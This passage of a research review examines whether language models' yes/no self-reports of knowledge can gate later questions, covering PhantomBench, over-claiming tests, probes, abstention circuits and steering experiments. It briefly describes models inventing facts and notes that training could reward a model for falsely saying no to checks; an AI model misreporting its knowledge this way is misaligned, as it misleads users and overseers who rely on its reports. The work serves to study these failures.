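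But the gap alone can't show which format gets the truth, because the extra yeses in the grouped format might come from a yes bias. People do have one. In another of the experiments that Schuman and Scott report, 47% agreed in 1974 that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women, but only 33% chose that view from a list of alternatives. (The list also mentioned that the sexes might be equally suited, which could account for part of the difference.)

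Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) compared people's answers in the German survey with official records. They found strong support for deliberate underreporting and less for yes bias, and answers to the grouped questions were more accurate. But they also found that underreporting doesn't always occur. The earlier study by Kreuter and colleagues, which could also check some answers, found that grouping didn't improve accuracy and led to more missing answers to the follow-ups.

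Underreporting also does not always increase when one would expect it to. Bach and colleagues found only limited evidence that people who were reluctant to take part underreported more than willing ones. *Motivated Misreporting*, Eckman's overview of this research, describes a study that found no decline in the quality of answers from more than 10,000 people who completed four rounds of a US spending survey. Smartphone users, for whom a survey is more of a burden, said yes to no fewer filter questions than others but gave poorer answers to the follow-ups. Interviewers also seem to contribute to the underreporting, as Tourangeau, Kreuter and Eckman (2015) note in *Motivated misreporting*. They may do so because they too want to finish.

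There is no reason to expect these percentages in a model's answers, because a model doesn't get bored or impatient to finish. It also can't learn what a yes leads to if each check is in a new conversation. In one long conversation, it can see that every yes has brought a harder question, and whether that changes its later answers needs testing. Training could produce a similar result if developers penalize wrong answers to target questions but not a "no" to the check, because this rewards the model for saying no to things it knows. Grouping the checks would not fix that, but it is an easy precaution against the effects of a shared conversation.

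### Invented items among real ones

A list of real things can't reveal false passes on its own, because a researcher usually can't tell whether someone who claims to know them is exaggerating. For *The Over-Claiming Technique* (2003), Delroy Paulhus and colleagues asked people to rate their familiarity with various people, events, products and other items, a fifth of which were invented. This test measures knowledge by how much more often someone claims to know real items than invented ones, and bias by how readily they claim familiarity overall.

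Suppose one person claims to know 70% of the real items and 10% of the invented ones, and another claims to know 95% and 60%. The second person would look better informed if the list had only real items. But subtracting the invented-item percentage from the real-item percentage gives 60 points for the first person and only 35 for the second.

Paulhus and colleagues found that people with a high bias score also tended to rate themselves too favourably on other measures, and that the score was independent of cognitive ability. The score remained valid when they warned people that some items were invented. The scoring works equally well for models, and researchers have since included invented names in tests of models. The link to vanity does not apply to models, since a model may claim to know a made-up name because it has a general tendency to answer yes or because the name resembles a real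 one.

The technique also misses some false passes in both people and models. Someone who claims to know a real but obscure novel gets credit even if they have never heard of it. To find those cases, the researcher has to follow the yes with a question that only someone who knows the novel could answer.

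## Experiments on whether a model's yes or no can be trusted

Any claim to know an invented thing must be false, so invented things are as useful for testing models as for testing people. Jung and Gonen made up 62,411 of them for PhantomBench. They asked models about each one directly ("Is there anything called X?") and in ways that take its existence for granted ("Where did X take place?"). The first kind of question could serve as a check and the second as a target question, so comparing the two shows whether models do better on the check.

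### Invented concepts

About three fifths of the concepts (36,901) are technical terms from medicine, science and law. Jung and Gonen made them by replacing half the words of a real term, either with words from other terms or with blends of two words. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", where "entermolecule" blends "enteric" and "macromolecule". The other 25,510 are names, mostly of events. Jung and Gonen made these by splitting real names into common patterns, such as "Battle for", and rarer, more specific parts, such as "Wagner", and then recombining the pieces.

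Recombining words sometimes produces a real name by accident, so Jung and Gonen searched for all 109,573 candidates in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents, and discarded the 28% that appeared at least once. They then removed some of the names that shared a pattern. A later web search on a sample of 2,260 concepts flagged 4.6% as existing, but leaving those out barely changed the results. Two people also rated samples and found no significant difference in plausibility between the invented concepts and rare real ones, though they found the invented names less specific. For instance, "Delta Air train crash" could pass for a loose description of a real accident.

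The direct questions include both existence checks ("Is X a real thing?") and knowledge checks ("Have you heard of X?"), and the published figures combine them. If the concept is invented, the right answer to both is no. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply abstained, which included expressing doubt or asking for more context. Any other reply counted as a hallucination, so a "hallucination" on a direct question means the model wrongly passed the check. The judge agreed with four human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.

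Six fairly small open models answered questions about the full set. The table gives their hallucination rates, averaged over the 17 sources of concepts.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0% | 13.8% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% | 50.5% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 11.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.8% |
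| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2% | 24.5% | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5% | 86.7% | 76.7% | 83.5% |
| Average | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% |

If an operator had asked the direct question first and withheld "What is it?" whenever a model answered no, the models would have been asked to define only 16.2% of the invented concepts on average. They could therefore have made up meanings for at most that share, down from 33.4% without the check. The actual figure could be lower, because a model may accept that something exists and then decline to define it. Jung and Gonen asked the questions separately, so this estimate assumes that asking the direct question first wouldn't change the later answer.

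A check would be much less useful for some models. Gemma 3 accepted nearly half of the invented concepts as real. Llama 3.1 accepted 10.0% of the concepts when asked directly but gave a date for only 1.4%, so a yes/no question is not always the easier one. Jung and Gonen suggest that models are more likely to invent an answer when the question leaves more room for a plausible one. Consistent with this, models hallucinated more when asked about a term's etymology, uses or related ideas than about its date or place.

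### Larger and newer models

Jung and Gonen tested 17 more models on smaller parts of the benchmark. The next table shows results for six of them on 1,060 invented terms and 1,200 invented names. GPT-OSS 20B is an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before answering, and it was run at its lowest effort setting.

| Model | Terms: exists? | Terms: meaning | Names: exists? | Names: where? |
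|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 14.2% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 8.7% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 9.0% | 27.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 54.8% | 4.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% | 8.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 43.1% |

These models rarely accepted an invented concept when asked about it directly, but they often answered other questions that assumed it was real. GPT-OSS recognised more than 95% of the invented names as unreal and still gave a location for 80% of them. Asking first would help such a model far more than it would help Gemma 3. The Gemini models accepted invented names at rates similar to the 5–20% that Wang and Song found when they asked newer models about made-up people.

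Larger models weren't always more reliable. The 70B version of Llama had fewer false passes on terms than the 8B version (10.9% against 14.3%) but made up meanings almost twice as often (50.9% against 26.4%). Qwen 3 models generally improved with size up to 14B, but the 32B model gave locations for 43.1% of invented names, against 16.1% for the 14B model. Specialist training had mixed effects. MedGemma, a medical model, hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, against 90% for the general model it came from. SaulLM, a legal model, hallucinated on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, against 64% for its general counterpart.

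Models seem to treat invented concepts much like rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with those on rare concepts, but only at 0.31 with those on common ones. So even if users seldom ask about things that don't exist, the results may carry over to obscure topics, where there are real facts to get wrong.

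### What a "no" is worth

A model that answered no to everything would get a perfect score on invented concepts, so Jung and Gonen also tested common real concepts, which each appear at least 500 times in Dolma. The models that abstained most on invented concepts (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more on the real ones. Part of their good performance may therefore come from a general tendency to abstain, which would make a background check wrongly block questions about concepts the model knows.

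These abstention rates combine all the question types, though, so they don't give the rate of false blocks for the direct question alone. Some of the abstentions on common concepts were also reasonable. A model often accepted that a concept existed but said the concept had no particular date or place, which may well be correct for a branch of chemistry.

An abstention can contain false information. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining replies and found that 23 contained specific claims about related things. Of those 23, 11 included something false or non-existent. For instance, Mistral replied that the Delta Air train crash was not widely known, then described a supposed collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport in 2017. A check that accepts only a yes or no avoids this problem because the user never sees a longer reply.

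### Earlier evidence of the gap

Researchers noticed the difference between direct and indirect questions well before PhantomBench. In 2023, Hu and colleagues asked five models which Chinese classic they liked best, *Faustus* or *Hamlet*. All five accepted the premise, and four picked *Faustus*. When asked separately whether the two works are Chinese classics, all five correctly said no, so this check would have caught every error.

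Hu and colleagues presented these exchanges as a case study and did not measure how often the pattern occurs. Their questions contradict something the model knows, whereas PhantomBench asks about invented names, for which the model has nothing to recall. They also showed that training can reduce the problem without a separate check. After training on as few as 256 examples, models with more than a billion parameters could tell false-premise questions from sound ones more than 70% of the time. One model that was also trained on general questions caught 86.7% of the false premises and wrongly objected to only 1.4% of general questions.

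Another early experiment, *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), tested whether a yes/no question is the best way to expose an invented reference. The researchers had six models each list 1,000 titles of computer science publications, and counted a title as invented if a Bing search found no match. They then had each model check its own titles in two ways. In the direct method, they asked the model ten times whether the publication existed and used the share of yes answers as a score. In the indirect method, they asked it three times, in separate sessions, who wrote the publication, and used the model to measure how well the lists of authors agreed. They borrowed the indirect method from detectives, who question witnesses separately and compare their stories.

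| Model | Invented titles | Best single method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% | Both about equal |
| ChatGPT | 59.6% | Asking for the authors |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.2% | Asking for the authors |
| GPT-3 | 73.6% | Asking for the authors |
| Llama 2 13B | 76.7% | Yes/no question |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.3% | Yes/no question |

With GPT-4, the plainest yes/no wording reached an AUROC of 0.887 and the question about authors reached 0.878. Neither method worked well with GPT-3 or the two smaller Llama models. For those Llama models, the yes/no question worked best when it mentioned that a language model had produced the reference. Combining the two methods gave the best results for every model.

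The direct method tended to miss invented titles that sounded plausible, such as a survey of some topic. Asking repeatedly who wrote a book could also mislead. GPT-4 invented the book *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named the same two authors all three times, because they wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. Consistent answers therefore don't prove that something exists. All six models are now obsolete, but their errors resemble those of people who guessed what the Monetary Control Act was from its name.

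### Self-rated knowledge and later accuracy

Asking about invented names can reveal when a model falsely claims knowledge, but testing whether a yes predicts a correct answer to the target question requires real names. Münch, Safaei and colleagues (2026) used both in *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, a microbiology study led by the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research in Germany. They asked each model to rate its knowledge of a bacterium as limited, moderate or extensive, or to answer "NA" if the species wasn't real or the model had no information about it.

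One experiment tested 57 models on 200 invented species in four equal groups. Some names were plain English ("Amber Field") and some were invented Latin ("Solispira lumina"). The others combined a real genus with an invented species ("Mycobacterium ferrum") or an invented genus with a real species ("Temporibacter coli"). Across all models, 34% of the replies claimed at least limited knowledge. GPT-5 nano claimed it for 0.5% of the names, GPT-5 for 2.5% and Grok 4 for 4%, while the small Llama 3.2 3B claimed it for 92%.

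Many of the false claims were of only limited knowledge. *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, on the project's website, also gives results that count only claims of moderate or extensive knowledge. By that measure, the worst models made false claims roughly 65% of the time and the best no more than 0.5%. An operator using a graded scale could treat "limited" as a no, which would reduce false passes but probably also block some questions the model could answer.

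For real bacteria, the researchers compared each self-rating with how well the model then described the species' traits, such as its shape or whether it forms spores. This is close to a two-stage check on background knowledge, because the model is asked about the organism before being asked for a particular fact about it. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each possible answer so that a model can't score well by always giving the most common one. Balanced accuracy was 72.6% after a rating of "limited", 76.2% after "moderate" and 79.7% after "extensive".

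The ratings contained information, but the difference between the top and bottom levels was only about seven points, and it depended heavily on the trait. The next table shows how accuracy changed when the researchers kept only the species that models rated "extensive".

| Trait | Change in balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gram staining (a standard test of the cell wall) | +28.7 points |
| Causes disease in plants | +11.5 points |
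| Biosafety level | +4.3 points |
| Ability to move | −0.5 points |
| Tolerance of extreme environments | −7.0 points |

A single check on the organism can't be equally useful for every question about it. This one wouldn't help an operator who plans to ask about extreme environments.

The ratings also mean different things from different models. GPT-4o mini rated its knowledge as extensive for 1,391 of the 3,884 real species in the test, while GPT-4 did so for only 111. GPT-4's ratings also followed the number of Google results for each species much more closely, with a correlation of 0.70 against 0.36 for GPT-4o mini. Since GPT-4o mini is the smaller model, it probably claimed extensive knowledge more readily rather than knowing more. All 22 models in this comparison gave the same rating to only 91 species. Some disagreement is legitimate because different models know different things, but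 an operator can't assume that "extensive" indicates as much knowledge in one model as in another.

### Sensitivity to wording

A false pass may come from the question and not only from the model. Münch and colleagues tried three wordings on their invented bacteria. The first gave the model no "NA" option. The second added it, and the third also spelled out what each level meant, for example by tying "limited" to fewer than ten scientific articles. The false passes of Llama 3 8B fell only from 98% to 97.5% when the option appeared, but fell to 74% with the definitions. For this model, permission to say no made almost no difference, and clear criteria made some. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku had at most 1.5% with any wording. (They could apparently refuse even without an "NA" option, since the scoring on the project's website treats a refusal as correct.)

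Even changes that don't affect the meaning can alter the result. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, compared six methods of deciding whether a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question. None is exactly a knowledge check, but two also involve asking the model a direct question after it has answered, either whether its answer is correct or whether it needs more information. The other four use the answer's probability, a confidence score the model states, a probe, and an added "none of the above" option.

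The researchers then added spaces or typing errors, shuffled the answer options, or put one solved example before the question. With Mistral 7B on MMLU, a set of academic questions, shuffling the options changed 37% of the decisions about whether the model's answer was correct. Some of these decisions changed because shuffling often changed the answer that the model was judging. The method's overall score for detecting gaps in knowledge stayed at about 0.50 across the harmless changes to the prompt, so the score alone made the method look stable even though it was rejecting different questions.

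The solved example had a larger effect on the question about needing more information. Of the questions that Mistral rejected at least once, with or without the example, it rejected only 2% both times. Zhao and colleagues think the model copied the example, in which the answer was "No". An operator who includes a sample exchange in a knowledge check could accidentally teach the model which answer to give.

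The study compared Mistral's stated confidence score with a "none of the above" option as ways to judge whether the model knew an answer. The two methods agreed on only 7% of questions in HellaSwag, a set about everyday situations, and on 54% in MMLU.

Different cut-offs can produce such low agreement even when two methods rank the questions in exactly the same order. If one method accepts 95% of questions and another rejects 95%, they can agree on at most 10%. Some of the automatically chosen cut-offs were extreme, as high as 0.98 or as low as 0.01. In one test of the stated confidence score on HellaSwag, Zhao and colleagues replaced extreme cut-offs with 0.5, and the score's consistency under shuffling rose from 0.05 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. Poor cut-offs therefore caused much of the inconsistency there, though 0.48 is still low. Using a larger model didn't reliably help. With Llama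 70B, the method of asking whether the answer was correct still agreed with the other methods only about half the time.

These experiments used multiple-choice questions, so the effects of shuffling the options don't apply to a plain "Do you know X?" An operator should still test several wordings of a check and look at which questions each one blocks, as well as how many.

### Yes bias and knowledge of one's own limits

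In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(IK), a model's own estimate of the probability that it knows an answer. They showed that models can learn to make this estimate through additional training, according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). This doesn't show that a model without such training gives a reliable yes. In 2023, Ren and colleagues studied a version in which a model judges, in ordinary words, whether it can answer a question before trying.

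Park and colleagues applied much the same test to more recent models in their trivia experiment. As the over-claiming technique does for people, they separated accuracy from a general readiness to say yes. They used two rates: how often the model says yes to questions it gets right (the hit rate) and how often it says yes to questions it gets wrong (the false alarm rate). Their measure, called d′ ("d-prime"), is

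d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve. A model that says yes equally often in both cases scores 0, however often that is. Park and colleagues regard 0.5 as low, 1.0 as moderate and 2.5 as nearly perfect. The two rates in this table follow from their published figures.

| Model | Yes when right | Yes when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
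| GPT 5.2 | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 52% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48% | 24% | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17% | 12% | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20% | 19% | 0.04 |

GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are about equally good at predicting which questions they will get right, but GPT 5.2 answers yes more readily. A stricter cut-off on the probability of a yes can correct for this. Gemma 3 4B usually answers no, so it has no bias towards yes, but its answers barely predict whether it will get the question right, so moving the cut-off can't make them reliable.

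The false alarm rates in this table are much higher than the best models' false-pass rates on invented names. GPT 5.2 said yes to 77% of the trivia questions it got wrong, whereas GPT-5 claimed knowledge of only 2.5% of the invented bacteria. The models and tests differ, so the size of the gap means little. A plausible reason for the gap is that a trivia question usually mentions real, familiar things, and the model has to judge whether it knows one particular fact about them, whereas an invented name is unfamiliar from the start. A check on background knowledge may therefore be easier to answer truthfully than a check on the answer itself, though it is also less informative about the target question.

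Training can improve a model's judgement of what it knows. Park and colleagues made many copies of a model with a little random noise added to the weights, scored each copy, and moved the model towards the copies that did best. A copy earned 2 points for saying yes and being right, 0 for saying yes and being wrong, and 1 for saying no. Subtracting 1 from each score gives the earlier rule, in which a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains. After many rounds, all five small models they trained had a d′ between 0.89 and 1.02, about the same as GPT 5.2.

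Park and colleagues tested whether the trained models had simply learned to say yes to famous topics. They first taught one small model facts about fictional events, which raised its accuracy on questions about them from about 1% to 52%. They then gave it the self-knowledge training, using only ordinary trivia. Its d′ on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which real-world fame can't explain. But the model had studied only half of the fictional questions, so it may have partly relied on whether a question looked familiar.

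Other research gives reason to doubt that models have much special insight into themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes tests in which models predicted their own behaviour, such as whether they would give in when a user pushed back. Their predictions were no more accurate than their answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general", and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own did. Factual knowledge may work differently, but it would be useful to test it the same way. If one model's yes predicts another model's accuracy as well as that model's own yes does, the yes probably reflects how well known the topic is.

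For a knowledge check, a judgement based on fame may be good enough, since it would block most obscure and invented names. It would fail where a model's knowledge doesn't match a topic's fame. For example, a model could wrongly claim to know about the latest edition of a famous festival, held after the model's training data ended.

Even a model that often admits ignorance may be overconfident when it does answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) gave 14 models 3,000 questions they were unlikely to be able to answer, about invented things, events after the models' training, very obscure facts, and details missing from a document they had just received. Models that declined to answer more often were not reliably better at matching their stated confidence to their accuracy when they did answer, though 14 models are too few to settle this.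 An operator should therefore measure how often a model is right after it says yes, rather than infer this from how often it says no.

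## Evidence from inside the model

Before a model answers yes or no, it computes lists of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text and updates them through many layers. The activations might be a better signal of what the model knows than its answer, and researchers have tested this both by reading them and by changing them.

### How a probe works

To build a probe, a researcher collects questions and labels each one, for example by whether the model answers it correctly. The researcher then feeds each question to the model and records the activations at the end of the question, before the model writes anything. A simple classifier learns how to weight these numbers:

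z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

probe score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Here the h's are the activations. Training the classifier sets the w's and b so that the score is near 1 for questions with one label and near 0 for the others, and it doesn't change the language model.

With thousands of activations and perhaps only a few hundred questions, a classifier can easily memorise its examples, so the researcher has to test it on new ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random question from one group scores higher than a random question from the other. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1.0.

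A simpler method averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction. A question's position along that direction serves as a score. Researchers can also steer the model by adding the direction to its activations as it runs. If the model's behaviour changes, the direction has some influence on that behaviour, which a probe's accuracy alone can't show.

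### Familiar names and invented answers

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a signal that a model recognises a name. They asked the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They treated a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and left out the rest.

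They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a small number of "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on known names than on unknown ones, or the reverse, and chose the features that best separated the two across all four kinds of name. The best ones were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

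These features affect whether the model answers. Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2B chat model 100 questions about unknown names while changing the strength of each feature. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost every question, and removing its direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. For example, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the known-name feature. The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

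*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In this account, the model refuses by default, and features that respond to known names suppress the refusal. If those features respond when they shouldn't, the model makes something up. In Gemma, the unknown-name feature had the larger effect, which looks more like unfamiliar names triggering a refusal than familiar names switching one off. But in both accounts, the model can start to answer because it recognises the name, even if it lacks the particular fact.

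This mechanism predicts false passes, because a name can seem familiar to a model that knows nothing about it. "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" consists of familiar words in a familiar pattern. If that is enough to activate the known-name features, the model may answer yes to the check, and the same features may stop it from refusing the target question. The check would then fail on the names that the model is most likely to invent facts about. With a famous name, the yes is correct, but familiarity could still lead the model to make up a birthday it never learned.

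Ferrando and colleagues also asked the two Gemma models directly whether they knew a name, using the prompt "Are you sure you know the" followed by the type of thing and its name. Both models leaned towards yes even for unknown names, although their activations differed between known and unknown names. Strengthening the known-name feature made the 2B model lean slightly further towards yes, so its answer depends at least partly on the same signal as its refusals.

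Something besides whether a model recognizes a name must also affect its answer. GPT-OSS rejected nearly all the invented names in PhantomBench when asked about them directly, but usually gave a location when a question assumed they were real.

### How a model decides to answer

A model can also detect a problem with a question and answer anyway. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the questions had no definite answer, and others came with documents that lacked the necessary information. The results therefore apply more to premise checks than to gaps in a particular model's knowledge.

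The researchers compared each model's score for the most likely first word of an answer with its score for the most likely first word of an abstention, such as "unsure". The higher score predicted whether the model would answer or abstain 97.6% of the time. The gap between the scores also separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81. Even so, the models favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

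To find out which parts of a model influence whether it answers or abstains, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable valve to each component. They trained the valves to make the model favour answering when a question was answerable and abstaining when it wasn't, while also pushing all the valves towards open in one run and towards closed in another. The components whose valves resisted the push, typically about 5% of the total, make up what they call the commit-abstain circuit. Components that favour answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining come later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

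Moderately strengthening the abstaining components reduced the share of unanswerable questions that models answered from 30% to 20%, but raised the share of answerable questions they abstained on from 32% to 42%. Like a stricter cut-off, it prevented some errors but caused others. The labels "abstaining" and "answering" are also only approximate, since removing the components that favour answering mostly turned abstentions into answers, the opposite of what one would expect.

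A separate classifier that reads the circuit's activity had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.78 for the model's own scores on the same test questions. It made the right choice 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own decisions, and wrongly declined only 13% of answerable questions. A classifier that read as many randomly chosen components was right only 69% of the time, so the choice of components matters. However, an existing method called HaMI, which reads the model's full activations, reached 79%. Most of the improvement was therefore available without identifying the circuit.

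Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, used questions closer to a knowledge check. They wrote pairs that differed only in a name, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about an invented novel, *Starlight Reverie*. From 64 pairs, they computed the average difference in activations and used it to steer Qwen3-4B on 128 new pairs. They also ran the experiment on Llama 3.2 3B.

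Adding this direction in Qwen's middle layers made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Random directions of the same size had no clear effect. But adding the direction also made the model decline more questions about real things, so steering changed how cautious the model was but may not have made it better at telling real names from invented ones.

Itai and colleagues also calculated directions for ambiguous questions and harmful requests, and compared them with the direction for missing knowledge using cosine similarity, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The missing-knowledge direction had a similarity of 0.19 to the harmful-request direction and 0.16 to the ambiguity direction. These overlaps are small but can matter. When asked who plays Susie Trenton in the film *When We First Met*, Qwen at first responded that it didn't recall such a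 character. After the researchers subtracted the harmful-request direction, it named an invented actress, Emily Lacey. Making a model less likely to refuse requests on safety grounds might therefore also make it more likely to invent facts. Whether this would also increase false passes on a yes/no check is untested.

### Questions with false assumptions

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, by Benedikt Wagner, makes the most direct comparison of probes with verbal checks, using five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The first experiment used SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions. It compared the model's confidence in the words of its answer with the score from a probe trained to recognise unanswerable questions. The table gives the average scores for Gemma 2 2B, scaled so that 0 is typical.

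| Type of question | Confidence in the answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, and the model was right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, but the model was wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

An operator can use a model's confidence to identify right answers, but not to distinguish wrong answers to reasonable questions from answers to unanswerable ones. The probe is useful for that distinction but not for identifying right answers, so preventing both kinds of error requires both signals. Across the five models, the probes detected unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97–0.99, while classifiers trained on confidence reached only 0.54–0.67.

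The probes' near-perfect result is less impressive than it looks, because a probe can do well on SelfAware by recognising the style of a question. The dataset's unanswerable questions come from different sources and use different vocabulary from the answerable ones. Wagner trained another classifier on only the words in each question, without a language model, and it reached 0.87.

A harder dataset, CREPE, avoids most of this problem. It contains real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them rest on a false assumption. Wagner used 500 questions with a false assumption and 500 without one. The premise check asked each model whether the question rested on a false premise, and the P(IK) check asked whether the model could answer it correctly. Wagner scored both checks by the probability of yes or no, so a badly chosen cut-off can't explain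 the results.

| Model | P(IK) | Premise check | Words only | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The trained probe beat the premise check on every model, but by only 0.04 to 0.08 on four of the five. Its lead was larger on Qwen2.5 3B, where the premise check scored below chance. Subtracting average activations, a simpler method, scored 0.74–0.78, higher than the trained probe. The activations seem to contain more information about false assumptions than the models' answers do, but much less than the SelfAware results suggest.

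With an AUROC of about 0.7, a filter strict enough to block most false-premise questions also blocks most sound ones. Wagner chose cut-offs meant to keep each model from answering 15% or more of the false-premise questions. For four of the five models, the cut-off passed a statistical test of that limit. On the final test questions, these four filters let through only 7–9% of the false-premise questions, but also only 9–25% of the sound ones.

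Wagner next tested whether a probe could improve a model's replies. Llama 3.1 8B received 120 false-premise questions and 120 sound ones that the probe hadn't trained on. With an ordinary prompt, it never explicitly challenged a false premise. When also told to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises, but also 57% of the sound ones. It claimed, for instance, that Neosporin is not an antibiotic. Wagner then used the probe to select the most suspicious 35% of questions and added the instruction only to those.

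| When the model received the instruction | Llama: false premises challenged | Llama: sound premises challenged | Qwen2.5 7B: false | Qwen2.5 7B: sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| For a random 35% of questions | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| For the 35% chosen by the probe | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

The paper describes this as tripling the precision of Llama's challenges. Precision usually means the share of challenges that are justified, and by that definition it rises only from 56% to 75%. Both figures depend on half the test questions having false premises. If only a quarter did, as in CREPE as a whole, the same challenge rates would give a precision of about 30% without the probe and 50% with it.

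A justified challenge can still include a wrong correction. When the instruction was always present, an automated comparison with reference corrections confirmed the correction in only 53% of Llama's explicit challenges to false premises. The comparison probably missed some correct answers that were worded differently.

Another of Wagner's experiments, closer to a knowledge check, compared prominent countries with ones whose capitals Gemma 2 2B doesn't reliably know, such as Nauru and the Comoros. Features inside the model identified the obscure countries with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for the uncertainty in its output. The features still scored 0.96 on a subset matched for population, which is some evidence that the result doesn't simply reflect how famous each country is. As in the experiments on models' answers, recognising an unfamiliar name seems easier than spotting a false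 assumption about familiar things.

### Estimating knowledge before answering

The probes described so far need labelled examples. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* describes a method, Internal Confidence, that needs none. The method asks the model whether it can answer a question accurately and calculates the probability of "yes" from the activations before the model writes anything. The usual calculation uses only the last layer at the last token of the prompt. Internal Confidence repeats it at other layers and positions, then averages the results, giving most weight to those near the end.

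The researchers tested whether these scores predicted which questions a model would get right. They used general trivia, school science questions and mathematical word problems. The table compares the AUROC of the ordinary probability of "yes" with that of Internal Confidence.

| Model | Trivia: ordinary | Trivia: Internal Confidence | All three sets: ordinary | All three sets: Internal Confidence |
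|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The averaged score was a better guide than the ordinary one for the two larger models, but not for the smallest. Since there was no training on examples, the improvement means that the larger models' earlier layers or positions contain useful information that the final yes or no partly loses. Even the best average, 0.67, would leave many false passes and false blocks.

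This method's main advantage is speed. On the mathematical problems, it took 0.3 seconds per question with Qwen2.5 14B, while methods that first generate an answer took 10 to 181 seconds. Its AUROC of 0.67 was about as good as most of theirs, which ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. An operator could use it to decide quickly which questions to look up or pass to a larger model.

Ferrando and colleagues also found it harder to predict wrong answers than to recognise names. They searched an earlier Gemma 2B chat model for features that differed between right and wrong answers and found one that predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. This feature is also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

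### Answers that models almost never give

A model can also contain information about a correct answer that it almost never produces. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested this with about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. They had Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B each answer every question 1,000 times, and added the correct answer to the list if it was missing. They then scored the answers in several ways and measured

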